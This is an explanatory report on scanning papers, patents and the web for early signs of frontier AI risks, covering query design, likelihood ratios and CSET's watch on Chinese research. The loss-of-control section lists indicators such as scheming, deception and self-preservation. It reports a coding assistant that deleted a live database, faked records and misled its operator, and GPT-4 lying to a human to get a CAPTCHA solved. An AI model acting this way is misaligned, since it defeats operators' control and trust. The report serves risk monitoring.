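# Searching publications, patents and the web for early warning of frontier AI risks

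## What is searched, and what would count as a warning

Information about artificial intelligence (AI) research appears in scientific papers, patents, company filings, computer code, news stories and online posts. Some analysts run the same queries over large collections of these public documents at regular intervals and read the results, hoping to learn of a dangerous capability or research programme early enough to act. Epidemiologists watch for disease outbreaks in much the same way, and conservation biologists watch for new threats to wildlife.

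Suppose an analyst has only public documents and wants to know whether anyone is building AI that improves itself. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, in which a system finds changes that make it better, and the better system is then better at finding the next change. The obvious first step is to search for the phrase on arXiv, the free website where AI researchers post papers as preprints, usually before a journal has reviewed them. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports such a search, run on 17 October 2026. The search was meant to help assess how well these papers support their claims, but the analyst can use its log too. Twelve queries on titles and abstracts found 173 different papers. Only 20 were posted before 2026, 16 in the first six months of 2026, 31 in July and August, 51 in September, and 55 in October by the day of the search.

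That curve is steep enough to alarm somebody, but it is hard to interpret. Four of the 173 papers used the phrase in an unrelated sense, and another 55 were theory, surveys, benchmarks, proposals and the like, which leaves 114 whose authors had built and run an improvement loop. The search also missed a good deal. Chen and colleagues took 20 works that an earlier survey had chosen as representative of self-improving AI, and found only 2 of them among the 173. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey that gathered papers along seven threads of research and then added more, ended up with 1,250 from 2024 to 2026. It also includes more modest work, such as systems that only refine their own output within fixed bounds.

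### The dangers, and why anyone looks for them in documents

Analysts search these collections because of three concerns about frontier AI: self-improvement, misuse and loss of control. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, including those that companies have built but not yet released. Misuse is when somebody uses a system to mount a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. Loss of control is when people can no longer reliably direct or stop a system. Misuse and loss of control both appear in the International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment backed by more than 30 countries. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a news brief on that assessment, lists them under "malicious use" and "malfunctions", alongside systemic risks such as effects on the labour market.

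The remaining concern is AI that automates its own development, a more general form of the opening case. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that automation might speed up progress in AI capabilities more than it speeds up work on safety, and that people's ability to oversee the research might not keep pace.

The direct way to learn what a model can do is to test it, but the tester needs access to the model and has to know that it exists. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI* discussion paper, researchers and users often discover capabilities that testing before release missed. Fattahi (2026), summarizing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, adds that models are learning to distinguish safety tests from real use, which makes the results less reliable. Searching public documents is less direct, but it requires neither access to the model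 nor cooperation from its developer. However, the analyst learns only what somebody chose to write down and publish, often late.

Another method is to ask experts. *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice* (Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland, 2024) describes how conservation scientists do this every year. About 25 of them each submit two to five issues anonymously and score the whole pool. They then research a shortlist, meet to debate it, and score again until 15 issues remain. Experts can draw on unpublished work, and nobody has to guess the right keyword first. But in Wintle and colleagues' experience, they also tend to drift towards issues that are important but already well known. The two methods can be used together. *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends* (Probasco and Schoeberl, 2024), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology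 (CSET), reports that past technology forecasts have generally done better when they combined quantitative analysis with human judgment.

### What the databases hold

A record is any document that a search can return. For papers, the search usually covers a description of the document rather than its full text. This description can include the title, the abstract, the authors, their affiliations (the institutions they work for), the works they cite, and subject codes that an author or professional indexer has added. Databases differ in which of these they keep, so the searches an analyst can run depend on the database.

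Scopus, which the publisher Elsevier runs, covers journals, books and conferences. Its *Overview of Scopus Custom Data*, from February 2026, gives more than 100 million such records, over 2 billion cited references and about 2 million preprints. The preprints can be searched on the website but are not in the bulk file that Elsevier licenses. Elsevier's *Content Coverage Guide* gives figures for March 2023, when about 69 million of nearly 91 million records had an abstract. For the other quarter or so, a query could match only titles, keywords and index terms. Indexers add standard terms to the records of most journals so that a search can find a paper whose author chose an unusual word.

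Clarivate's Web of Science Core Collection is similar in size and more openly selective. According to Clarivate's *Web of Science Core Collection* page, it has over 101 million records, and in-house editors choose its journals, which now number more than 22,000. Preprints are in a separate product, which covers arXiv back to 1991, according to Clarivate's *Preprint Citation Index* page. An analyst who searches only the Core Collection may therefore learn of important developments in a field like AI late.

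arXiv itself holds more than three million papers, and its records are thin. Its help page *Title and Abstract Fields* lists title, authors, abstract, comments, a subject category and, for computer science, a code from a standard classification of the subject. There is no field for cited references. An author's employer appears only if the author typed it in beside the name, so a question like "what has this company's staff been posting?" takes extra work. The search engine has its own habits too. It treats different forms of a word as the same, with the result that "recursively self-improving" and "recursive self-improvement" each matched 161 abstracts in the search by Chen and colleagues, while "recursively improve itself" matched none.

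Even a very large corpus may miss work that appeared only in Chinese, and the gap is easy to overlook. CSET has merged Web of Science, arXiv and four other collections into a single corpus of over 259 million publications, with affiliations, funders and citation counts. The sources that Probasco and Schoeberl list for it do not include CNKI (China National Knowledge Infrastructure), the main database of Chinese-language journals and dissertations.

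The broadest source for patents is PATSTAT, from the European Patent Office (EPO). According to the EPO's *Are you new to PATSTAT?* page, it contains over 125 million applications from more than 100 countries, with bibliographic details and legal events, and is updated twice a year. Scopus also includes patents from five offices, but not from China's.

The web has no comparable catalogue. News, code repositories, company pages and social media each need their own tools, and Wintle and colleagues name three persistent difficulties: people may report an event online only after a delay, useful material is often behind paywalls or on internal networks, and most methods need the right keywords. Still, for the question about self-improving AI, some of the most direct evidence is on company websites, where a search of journal abstracts would not find it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from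 Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, have published figures on AI's part in their own research, including the productivity of their staff. OpenAI's figures also cover how often people had to step in when an AI agent was working on a task.

### Hits, misses and lead time

A query is the exact set of words, codes and logical operators (AND, OR, NOT) that an analyst uses to search a database. As an example of how to judge a query, suppose a collection has 10,000 records, 40 of which concern self-improving AI. The query returns 100 records, 20 of which are relevant.

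| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned by the query | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Not returned | 20 | 9,880 | 9,900 |
| Whole collection | 40 | 9,960 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of returned records that are relevant, here 20/100, or 20%. Recall, which medical researchers call sensitivity, is the share of all relevant records that the query returns, here 20/40, or 50%. Specificity is the share of irrelevant records that the query leaves out, here 9,880/9,960, or about 99.2%. Prevalence is the share of the whole collection that is relevant, here 40/10,000, or 0.4%. When relevant records are this rare, even a query with 99.2% specificity returns mostly irrelevant ones, in this case four out of five.

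The analyst can measure precision by reading the 100 returned records, but recall is harder to measure because it also depends on the 20 relevant records that the query missed. In the arXiv search, precision was 66% (114 of 173) if "relevant" means that the authors built and ran an improvement loop, and 98% if it includes anything on the subject. Recall is unknown. It may be low, since the search found 2 of 20 known works, but those works were hand-picked, so 10% is not a valid estimate.

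Lead time is the interval between the moment a search could first have raised an alert and the moment the development became generally known. For example, if a revealing patent application becomes public on 1 March, the database loads it on 1 April, and newspapers report the development on 1 July, the lead time is three months. The count starts in April because nobody searching that database could have found the application earlier. If a source updates only twice a year, a development can become generally known before the next update, which leaves no lead time.

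### Looking for the unexpected, or watching a known concern

People who search for early warnings for governments call this work horizon scanning, and they do it in two ways. Amanatidou, Butter and colleagues worked out the distinction during a European project on emerging science and technology, in *On concepts and methods in horizon scanning* (2012).

In exploratory scanning, the analyst has no particular issue in mind. The analyst searches for the name of a policy area alongside very general words ("breakthroughs", "threatening", "promising") and gathers a long list of signals from many sources. Experts then judge which signals might develop into important issues. Amanatidou and colleagues compare this to generating a hypothesis, and acknowledge that a completely unfocused search brings in material of doubtful quality. But the approach can identify important issues early. The conservation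 scientists' 2009 scan included microplastic pollution among its 15 issues, and when researchers surveyed conservation organisations the following year, 77% had not heard of it. By the time of a later review, five of the 15 issues had clearly grown in importance, six had developed moderately, three had not emerged, and one had had little effect.

In issue-centred scanning, the analyst first looks for documents that set out a full storyline, from present facts to a serious future impact, and then tests it as a hypothesis by searching for signals that support or contradict it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* summarises one such storyline from an essay by Anthropic. It begins with people writing all the code, then moves to chatbots and coding agents that help them, agents that hand work to other agents, and finally agents that design and train their own successors. An analyst could look for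 signs of each step in public documents. Amanatidou and colleagues warn that this kind of scanning does not predict anything. An issue can gather many supporting signals and a lot of policy attention, and then develop differently.

Misuse, loss of control and automated AI research are all known concerns, so searches for them are mostly issue-centred. Such searches are poor at finding dangers that nobody has named yet. Probasco and Schoeberl make a related criticism of keywords in general, that choosing them requires assumptions about which words matter and so biases the results towards what is already known.

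### When a result is a warning

Most publication counts show who is active in a field, where, and on what. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) points out that such counts summarise the state of AI research well but are weak on how its topics change, and looks for a pattern that comes before a topic's explosive growth. Even a reliable pattern of that kind would only help forecast how much people will publish on a topic, which is different from forecasting a danger.

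A warning has to be about something outside the documents, and it has to reach someone who can act on it. Wintle and colleagues give an example from Australia. A system that monitors online reports for animal and plant diseases picked up an outbreak of oyster herpes virus at a British farm that had bought used equipment from a French farm hit by the disease. Analysts then discovered that businesses the disease had closed were selling their equipment abroad, and the Australian government began to require decontamination of all used aquaculture equipment on arrival. One report was enough in this case because it pointed to a way the virus could reach Australia.

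Warnings can also be false alarms, raised when the feared development is not happening. Irrelevant records can be removed by reading their abstracts, as with the four papers that used "recursive self-improvement" in another sense, but every record behind a false alarm may be relevant. One of the 114 papers with a working loop describes A-Evolve-Training, a system for training a language model automatically. The system's internal score reached record highs while the outside measure it was supposed to improve did not move, and the paper does not treat the result as evidence of recursive self-improvement. Across the studies, 26 claimed that the improvement procedure itself had got better, but only 4 of those compared an earlier and a later procedure from the same starting point on an equal budget. The other claims may still be true. However, a fashion for the phrase "recursive self-improvement"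 would also make the number of relevant papers grow quickly, so that growth does not establish that the feared development is happening.

Whether an alert based on these 173 records in October 2026 would have been a false alarm depends on what it claimed. The papers support the claim that many more groups were now trying to build AI that improves itself, but the best available estimate is against the claim that AI progress had begun to feed on itself and would keep accelerating unaided. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) modelled the feedback loops by which AI speeds up AI research. Their rough calculation was that the loops were not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though they seemed to be getting stronger.

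The analyst has to decide beforehand which development they fear and what observation would suggest it has become more likely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level at which its own figures would trigger limits on the work, so an outsider who wants to treat those figures as a warning will have to choose one.

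## Choosing what to watch for

A query can only find documents, so an analyst has to work out which documents might appear before the development they fear. The analyst starts with the precursors, the things somebody must have or know before the development can happen. Getting them takes activity, such as hiring people or running experiments, and some of that activity leaves records.

A laboratory might want to build an AI system that can keep learning new skills by itself, in situations its designers did not foresee. It would need a great deal of computing power and a way round catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills when they train on new ones. To solve the forgetting problem, the laboratory would hire specialists and apply for grants, which would leave job advertisements, award notices and perhaps papers. To get the computing power, it would buy chips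 and find a building with a large electricity supply, and the local newspaper might well report the building's opening.

The chain can fail at any step. The laboratory might find a design that does not need the precursor, or do the work and publish nothing. But for somebody choosing what to watch, the more common problem is that the record appears and has an ordinary cause. Many organisations, for example, hire machine-learning specialists and open data centres.

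### How much an observation is worth

An indicator is an observable event or count that the analyst chooses in advance because it would be more likely if the feared development were under way. The likelihood ratio measures how good an indicator is. It is the probability of the observation if the development is under way, divided by the probability of the same observation if it is not. After seeing the observation, the analyst should multiply their earlier odds of the development by this ratio to get the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the observation is worthless as evidence, however alarming it looks.

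Here is an example with invented numbers. Of 1,000 universities, 100 are running a serious programme to build general AI, meaning broadly capable AI that can work in unfamiliar situations. Before the analyst sees any evidence, the probability that a given university has such a programme is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The analyst is considering two indicators. The first is opening an institute of AI, which 90 of the 100 universities with a programme have done, and 540 of the other 900. The second is winning a research grant at least twenty times the usual size, which 20 of the 100 have done, and 9 of the 900.

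| | New AI institute | Very large grant |
|---|---|---|
| Probability if there is a programme | 90% | 20% |
| Probability if there is no programme | 60% | 1% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.5 | 20 |
| Probability of a programme if the analyst finds the sign | 14% | 69% |
| Probability of a programme if the analyst looks and the sign is absent | 2.7% | 8.2% |

Nearly every university with a programme has an AI institute, but so do most universities without a programme, so finding an institute barely changes the estimate. A university with no institute, however, probably has no programme. Finding a very large grant raises the odds of a programme from 1:9 to 20:9, but 80 of the 100 programmes have no such grant, so the analyst learns very little from its absence.

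An indicator with a high likelihood ratio can still produce mostly false alarms if the development is rare. The query in the earlier example of 10,000 records had a ratio of about 62 (50% divided by 0.8%), but four out of five of its results were irrelevant. If an indicator with the same ratio were used to look for a programme that one university in 250 has, about four out of five of the universities it flagged would not have the programme.

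Weak indicators can add up because their ratios multiply. A university with both signs would have a combined ratio of 30 and a 77% probability of a programme. But this only holds if the two signs are independent, meaning that having one does not make the other more likely, either among universities with a programme or among those without. If funders give very large grants only to universities that already have an AI institute, the institute adds no further information and the ratio for the pair stays at 20.

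Nobody knows these percentages in real cases. People tend to skip the probability of the sign when there is no programme, though it is usually the easier of the two to estimate, because the analyst can count how often the sign appears at places nobody suspects.

### Milestones that others depend on

In *Artificial Canaries*, a chapter first published as a journal article in 2021, Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) propose a way to find the precursors most worth watching. They call these precursors canaries, after the birds miners took underground to warn of bad air.

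Researchers first pick the event that worries them and ask experts what stands in its way. The questions should stay within what each expert knows. A machine-learning researcher can only speculate about the milestones towards human-level AI but can describe the limitations of the methods they use every day, and a psychologist can name human abilities that machines still lack. Overcoming each limitation becomes a milestone. The experts then draw a causal graph, in which an arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A allows further progress on B. If they cannot agree on the arrows, they vote. Finally, they choose as canaries the milestones with many arrows leading out of them and the bottlenecks, which are milestones that every path to something important must pass through.

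Their first illustration, about manipulating voters, is entirely hypothetical. They would interview people who run online political campaigns, and might hear that targets stop chatting once they realise they are talking to a bot. Experts would then map the language skills a more convincing bot needs. One canary might be progress in sentiment analysis, software that detects feelings in text.

The second illustration uses real interviews from an earlier study by Cremer. In them, 25 experts from fields including computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience named what kept current methods from reaching high-level machine intelligence, roughly AI that matches an average adult on the mental abilities needed for economically useful work. The resulting map had three candidate canaries. One was the ability to represent things in separate parts that the system can recombine, which Cremer and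 Whittlestone thought would make grammar, mathematical reasoning and concept formation possible. Another was flexible memory, which continual learning would need. The last was "positing unobservables", or reasoning about things that a scene does not show, such as somebody's intentions.

However, Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves, without the experts, so they did not test the step that the choice of canaries depends on. They acknowledge that the map is far from definitive, and that one newly discovered connection could turn an ordinary milestone into a canary. They would set a low bar for what counts as a canary, because they think watching something unimportant is less harmful than missing a major change.

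The method should find milestones that are likely to appear if the feared event is near, which is one half of the likelihood ratio. If general AI really does require flexible memory, then anybody close to building it will have solved flexible memory, and an analyst who sees no progress there can worry a little less. The method does worse on the other half, which is how likely the milestone is when the event is not near. Many researchers have ordinary reasons to pursue a milestone that unlocks many abilities, so progress on it is likely either way, and a low bar lets in more milestones like that.

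Cremer and Whittlestone suggest automatically collecting and flagging new papers on each canary. A search could count papers about flexible memory, but an expert would have to read them to judge whether anyone had achieved it. The method also requires that somebody has already decided which event to fear, and that the canary appears early enough before whatever it unlocks to leave time to act. Cremer and Whittlestone also worry that a good map of which advances unlock others might help people build the feared technology sooner.

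### Signs that people are losing control of an AI system

During the Cold War, US intelligence analysts listed the preparations that would come before an attack, such as troop deployments and equipment build-ups, and watched for them. They called this method indications and warning. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) apply it to AI systems that their operators can no longer stop or correct. They work at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, and developed their indicators partly in closed discussions with AI companies and safety researchers.

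An indicator is a behaviour to watch for, and an indication is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. There are seven indicators.

| Indicator | Examples of what an observer would look for |
|---|---|
| Scheming (pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to obey) | Gaps in the system's written reasoning, invented justifications |
| Manipulation | Different behaviour towards people who are easier to influence |
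| Deception | Different answers under test and in real use |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown, returning to old behaviour after a safety update |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Unexpected network connections, unusual requests for permissions |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that only looked right in training) | Good results in training and harmful ones in new situations |
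| Model and behaviour drift | Changes to the model that nobody logged |

Most of this evidence is in the system operator's logs. Users might notice deception or a misgeneralised goal and post about it, but an outsider searching documents can learn of an unexpected network connection only from someone else's account.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues gathered many of their own indications from published accounts. They took one 2025 case from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. An AI coding assistant deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely told the operator that nobody could reverse the deletion. Another case came from a news story about tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release. The model hired a person online to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, and claimed to have poor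 eyesight when the person asked whether it was a robot.

A document search can therefore pick up all seven indicators, but only after somebody has noticed the behaviour and written about it. That may still be early enough to warn of something much worse. The number of such reports is harder to use, because it partly reflects how many people are looking. In some of the experiments that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite, researchers deliberately trained models to deceive, to see whether safety training would remove the deception. More funding for safety research would produce more papers of that kind, even if the models had not changed.

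The scheme also has warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, the behaviours appear only in research. At level 2, there are isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. At level 3, there are consistent patterns across several incidents. By level 5, the controls have failed and corrections do not work. Papers and incident reports usually make clear whether something happened in a laboratory or in real use, so a search could help tell level 1 from level 2.

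Level 4 needs more care because users of the scale have to decide how many of its marks are required. These include widespread incidents, strategic concealment, measurable harm, and three or more indicators in a single case. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see deception, self-preservation and scheming in the kind of behaviour that the coding assistant showed, so that incident alone could put the world at level 4 if one mark is enough, but not if all are required. Anyone who uses the scale should decide this before the next incident, when there will be pressure to choose the rule that gives the preferred result.

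### CSET's watch on Chinese research

CSET, the Georgetown centre with the merged corpus of publications, has tried to work through the whole process, from a feared development to search results. In *China’s Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) wanted to know who in China was taking what steps towards general AI. Intelligence analysts have established indicators for nuclear weapons, but there were none for general AI, because nobody agrees on what it is and nobody has built it. They therefore drew up two lists from their own reading.

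The first list has 31 general signs. Some are about people, such as the disappearance of significant researchers, the movements of known specialists and recruitment from abroad. Others are about money and equipment, including larger budgets, new buildings and concentrations of computing power. A few are more surprising, such as a rise in the breeding of monkeys and other primates for research, and a sudden run of articles that define "intelligence". The second list has 20 research topics, among them whole-brain emulation (copying a brain in software), machine learning that reuses old skills for new tasks, and the problem of controlling advanced AI.

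The entries would have very different likelihood ratios. "Algorithmic advances" and "hardware advances (in general)" would turn up every month in any country with a large computer industry. AI safety research is on both lists, presumably because people who are close to building a powerful system start to worry about controlling it, but so do people who have only read about one. Another entry is "reward hacking", which normally means that an AI system finds a way to score well without doing its task. An endnote defines it here as China taking part in international safety projects to win trust, so that monitors watch it less closely. A sincere safety researcher and an insincere one would leave the same records, so the ratio for that sign must be close to 1. Hannas and colleagues did not estimate any ratios, although they proposed surveying AI experts periodically and using the answers to decide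 which results an analyst would see first.

To use the lists, the team built a database of organisations and people. They started with the roughly 30 institutions they had already identified, then added speakers from conferences on general AI since 2009, scientists at institutes for brain-inspired AI, and researchers whose papers matched a small set of search terms. They could then draw networks of who worked where and who wrote with whom.

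The team then turned the indicators into a bilingual list of keywords and periodically searched its own database, the CSET corpus and the web for them. In 2022 that corpus included CNKI, the Chinese journal database missing from CSET's list of sources two years later. New matches produced alerts. For the web, a program sent the queries to major search engines, removed duplicates and presented the results for a person to sort. For news, the team collected feeds from Google News and LexisNexis, a commercial news archive, and plotted how often each keyword appeared over time.

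The system was a pilot, and the team knew how much labour the work required. They thought that anyone who expected "data science" to do the job alone had never struggled with messy foreign-language data. They proposed a modest permanent version with eleven posts, six of them for linguists.

### Xiamen, where the team already had a suspicion

Hannas and colleagues describe two cases, one they call a success and one they call a failure. The success concerns Xiamen University, where Hugo de Garis, a researcher who hoped to build an artificial brain, started a project with about 20 people in 2008. The project ended in 2011, and a worldwide survey of general AI projects removed it from its list in 2017. The CSET team stayed interested in the university because of that history, and in 2021 they searched their database and the web for signs that the work had resumed.

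The team found that Xiamen University had a reinvigorated Institute of Artificial Intelligence, with an unusually high number of tenured and tenure-track posts and partnerships with Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. One of the university's professors had said that solving catastrophic forgetting was the key to general AI. A dean and two colleagues had provided slides on the definition of general AI for a Chinese conference in 2020. Ben Goertzel, who had co-edited an early book on general AI, was a visiting professor. In the CSET corpus, the number of Xiamen papers on general AI fell after de Garis's project ended and then recovered, but never exceeded 16 a year. Xiamen researchers had also written papers with five organisations that had, or in the team's view would have, general AI programmes: 93 with Tencent, 46 with Huawei, 24 with Baidu, 16 with the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute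 of Automation and 11 with Alibaba.

The team concluded that Xiamen was moving back towards general AI, or may never have moved away from it. They found no active programme but thought this was "likely a distinction without a difference".

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The team's suspicion justified higher starting odds, because a university that has had one such project is more likely than most to have another. But the team looked for supporting facts at one university and did not check how common they were elsewhere. Counting the papers that five similar universities wrote with Tencent would have shown whether 93 was unusual. The count also does not appear to be limited to papers on general AI, and Hannas and colleagues note that it shows only that the networks exist.

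Several of the facts also overlap. Goertzel had about 34 publications with people affiliated to Xiamen, and one of his co-authors there, Jiang Min, had belonged to de Garis's original team and was still working on general AI. These facts largely describe one small group of people who know each other, so treating them as independent evidence would count the same connections more than once. If finding no programme counts against the university nearly as much as finding one, it is hard to see what result would have cleared it.

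### Wuhan, where the team missed the signs

The team's failure was overlooking Wuhan, a large inland city. In mid-2021 they ranked Chinese organisations by the number of AI papers each had published in CNKI journals in 2020. They were surprised to find Wuhan University's School of Information Management in second place and two other Wuhan institutions in the top twenty. The ranking also included figures for 2015.

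| Organisation | Papers in 2015 (rank) | Papers in 2020 (rank) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan University School of Information Management | 1,037 (1st) | 1,249 (2nd) | 20% |
| Wuhan University of Technology | 345 (42nd) | 632 (17th) | 83% |
| Huazhong University of Science and Technology, Wuhan | 459 (25th) | 595 (20th) | 30% |
| Sichuan University College of Computer Science | 502 (18th) | 889 (5th) | 77% |
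| Renmin University of China, Beijing | 221 (80th) | 770 (7th) | 248% |
| All twenty organisations in the ranking | 10,866 | 15,948 | 47% |

This is weak evidence that anything new was happening in Wuhan. The School of Information Management wrote half of the papers from the three Wuhan institutions, and it had ranked first five years earlier. Its output had grown by 20%, against 47% for the twenty organisations together, although the comparison is a little unfair because ranking by 2020 output favours organisations that have grown. Schools of information management also study how people store, find and use information, so they can publish many papers that involve AI without trying to build more general AI. If a jump in the ranking were a warning sign, Renmin University and Sichuan University would have warranted concern before Wuhan did. Hannas and colleagues mention Sichuan's rise in an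 endnote.

In 2020 the team counted grants from China's National Natural Science Foundation for research connecting AI and the brain. They found 69 in 2018, averaging about $118,000, and 49 in 2019, averaging about $114,000. They left out two others because they were unusually large. One gave $2.8 million to Li Pengcheng for imaging the connections in the brain. The other gave $10.2 million, more than all 69 of the 2018 grants combined, to Luo Qingming for a system to map whole brains. Both were professors at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan.

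The team's own list of indicators includes increased budgets, but routine data cleaning had removed the most striking example. Setting extreme values aside makes sense when calculating an average, but anyone looking for a warning should read them first. Even so, a whole-brain mapping system is an expensive scientific instrument, and a funder might well pay for one without any thought of general AI.

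In hindsight there were other signs. Since 2016 a professor at another Wuhan university had sponsored annual conferences on general AI, and a disproportionate share of the attendees came from local institutes. The team also missed the Wuhan AI Computing Center, which began operating in May 2021. In the same month the Institute of Automation, Huawei and one of the city's development zones announced plans for a "Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform". By then a keyword match would have been enough, since the Chinese for "general artificial intelligence" was in the platform's name and on the team's keyword list. An alert triggered by the grants when the team compiled them would have come perhaps a year before that announcement.

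But the team picked these signs after they knew what had happened. To find out whether the signs would have worked as a warning, someone would have to count the Chinese cities where nothing further happened after a conference, an outsized grant or a new computing centre.

### What happened in Wuhan afterwards

*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes two institutes in Wuhan that are working towards general AI. The Institute of Automation leads one, Wuhan AI Research, which opened in December 2021 and planned to recruit 200 researchers. Peking University leads the other, which opened in November 2022 and has built a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society that its developers want to use in governing real cities. The computing centre had meanwhile grown from 100 petaflops to 400 by September 2024 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second).

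The team was right that Wuhan deserved attention, but the paper counts had pointed to the wrong people. Both of the new institutes have parent organisations in Beijing, and the School of Information Management has no part in the 2025 account. *China's Cognitive AI Research*, CSET's search for papers on topics that might lead to general AI, found that none of the 12 most prolific institutions was in Wuhan or Xiamen. The later evidence about Wuhan comes mainly from local newspapers, government notices and the institutes' own websites. These sources are good evidence that a building opened or a project was announced, but weaker evidence of how well the project works, since many of the people they quote are promoting their city or institute.

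Hannas and colleagues also write that the United States and its allies still lack a reliable system for tracking China's progress in AI, so the pilot had evidently not become the national programme they wanted. CSET continues to use similar signs. *Peer Watch*, its description of its current research on foreign technology, lists budgets, investment patterns, patent trends and recruitment as potential indicators.

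Specialists still disagree about how to interpret the signs from China. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) describes general AI as a top-priority project in the Communist Party's technology planning. *China’s Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) argues that China is putting AI into robots and drones partly as a path to general AI and partly for commercial reasons. *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (Ó hÉigeartaigh) argues that China's strategy prioritizes long-term development.

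Public statements of intent, one of the indicators on CSET's list, show why such disagreements last. An institute that wants funding has a reason to talk about general AI whether or not it is close to building it. An analyst who thinks such talk is common everywhere will give it a likelihood ratio near 1 and ignore the next announcement, while one who thinks Chinese institutes seldom announce a goal without pursuing it will treat the same announcement as a warning.

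## Building a keyword query

After choosing an indicator, an analyst has to turn it into words that a database can match. In medicine, specialist librarians sometimes spend weeks on one Boolean query, which combines terms with AND, OR and NOT (Wang, Scells and colleagues, 2025, *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews*). Some librarians start with the main ideas in the question and collect synonyms for each. Others start with a few papers they already know are relevant and use statistics to extract likely terms from them. In both cases, a person then revises the query by hand.

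### One search, three queries

An analyst looking for AI that improves itself has two ideas to search for, "AI" and "improves itself". They list alternative words for each idea and join them with OR, so each extra word can only add records. They then join the two ideas with AND, and any further idea joined this way can only remove records.

Several other tools control how closely a record has to match the query. Quotation marks keep a phrase together, so "neural network" does not match a paper on the neural basis of social networks. An asterisk stands for any ending, so `improv*` matches "improves", "improving" and "improvement", but also "improvisation". In Web of Science, a question mark stands for exactly one letter, so `generali?ation` matches both "generalisation" and "generalization". The analyst also chooses which fields to search. A word in the title is usually a better sign of a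 paper's subject than the same word in the abstract, but many relevant papers have it only in the abstract.

A proximity operator requires two terms to appear near each other. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a search for papers that define "AI model" and "AI system". A word related to defining had to appear within four words of the AI term. The operator is `W/4` in Scopus and `NEAR/4` in Web of Science. The search returned 864 papers from Scopus, 113 from Web of Science and 16 from IEEE Xplore, an engineering library.

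That search also excluded every paper with a keyword such as "female", "students", "covid-19", "fairness" or "energy", because a first attempt had returned many irrelevant papers with those keywords. Exclusions save a lot of reading, but the NOT operator removes a record regardless of what else it contains. The search would have excluded a paper that carefully defined an AI system if it also had "fairness" as a keyword.

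Here are three queries for self-improving AI, in roughly the syntax of Web of Science. All of them search titles and abstracts.

| Version | Query |
|---|---|
| Narrow | `"recursive self-improvement"` |
| Middle | `"recursive* self-improv*" OR "self-improving AI" OR "self-improving agent*" OR "self-improving model*"` |
| Broad | `((self OR itself OR "its own") NEAR/4 (improv* OR rewrit* OR retrain*)) AND (agent* OR "language model*" OR "neural net*")` |

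The next table tries them on five invented sentences from abstracts, assuming that the database treats a hyphen as a space.

| Sentence | Relevant? | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We survey recursive self-improvement in language models." | Yes | Match | Match | Match |
| "We present a self-improving agent that builds new tools." | Yes | – | Match | Match |
| "The agent rewrites its own training code and keeps whatever raises its score." | Yes | – | – | Match |
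| "Each generation of the system designs the training run for the next." | Yes | – | – | – |
| "Students who practised with a language model improved their self-confidence." | No | – | – | Match |

The narrow query returns few irrelevant records, and its results are easy to count from month to month, but it finds only records that use the phrase. In the arXiv search by Chen and colleagues, the other eleven queries added at most a dozen papers to those matching this phrase, and the whole search still missed most of the known works. Adding more variants of the same phrase evidently helps little.

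The middle query also finds papers that use the term "self-improving agent", and it adds little reading. However, it still finds only papers whose authors call their system self-improving.

The broad query can find a paper that simply describes what its system does, which might be the most revealing kind. It also returns papers about students' self-confidence. Adding `NOT student*` would remove these, but machine-learning researchers use "student" for a model that learns from another model's output. The exclusion could therefore hide papers about AI systems that train their successors, so it is safer to keep the irrelevant records and discard them during screening. Even the broad query misses a paper about a system that designs the next generation's training run. The analyst could add "generation" and "successor", but researchers would soon describe the same thing in other words.

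An analyst can run several versions of a query, each time excluding results already seen. Japanese patent searchers do this when they look for earlier inventions that might count against an application. Kawano, Marusaki and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Narrow Boolean Patent Searches from Search Feedback*, collected 38,397 reports of such searches, typically with ten queries each. In one search, about antennas, the searcher began with a combination of subject codes that returned 147 patents. A different classification code returned 7 patents that were not among those 147. The searcher then tried words such as "horizontal polarization" and "reflection", each time excluding all earlier results, and got sets of 76, 120 and 195. The two patents that the searcher cited came from the sets of 7 and 76.

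An analyst can run a narrow, a middle and a broad query, then read everything the narrow one returns, whatever the middle one adds, and a sample of what the broad one adds. This trial will suggest new terms and show which ones bring in irrelevant results. After that, an analyst who wants to follow the count over time should keep the query unchanged. If they add a term in June and the count jumps that month, they cannot tell whether the research changed or only the query, unless they also run the new version on the earlier months.

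### Taking the terms from the literature

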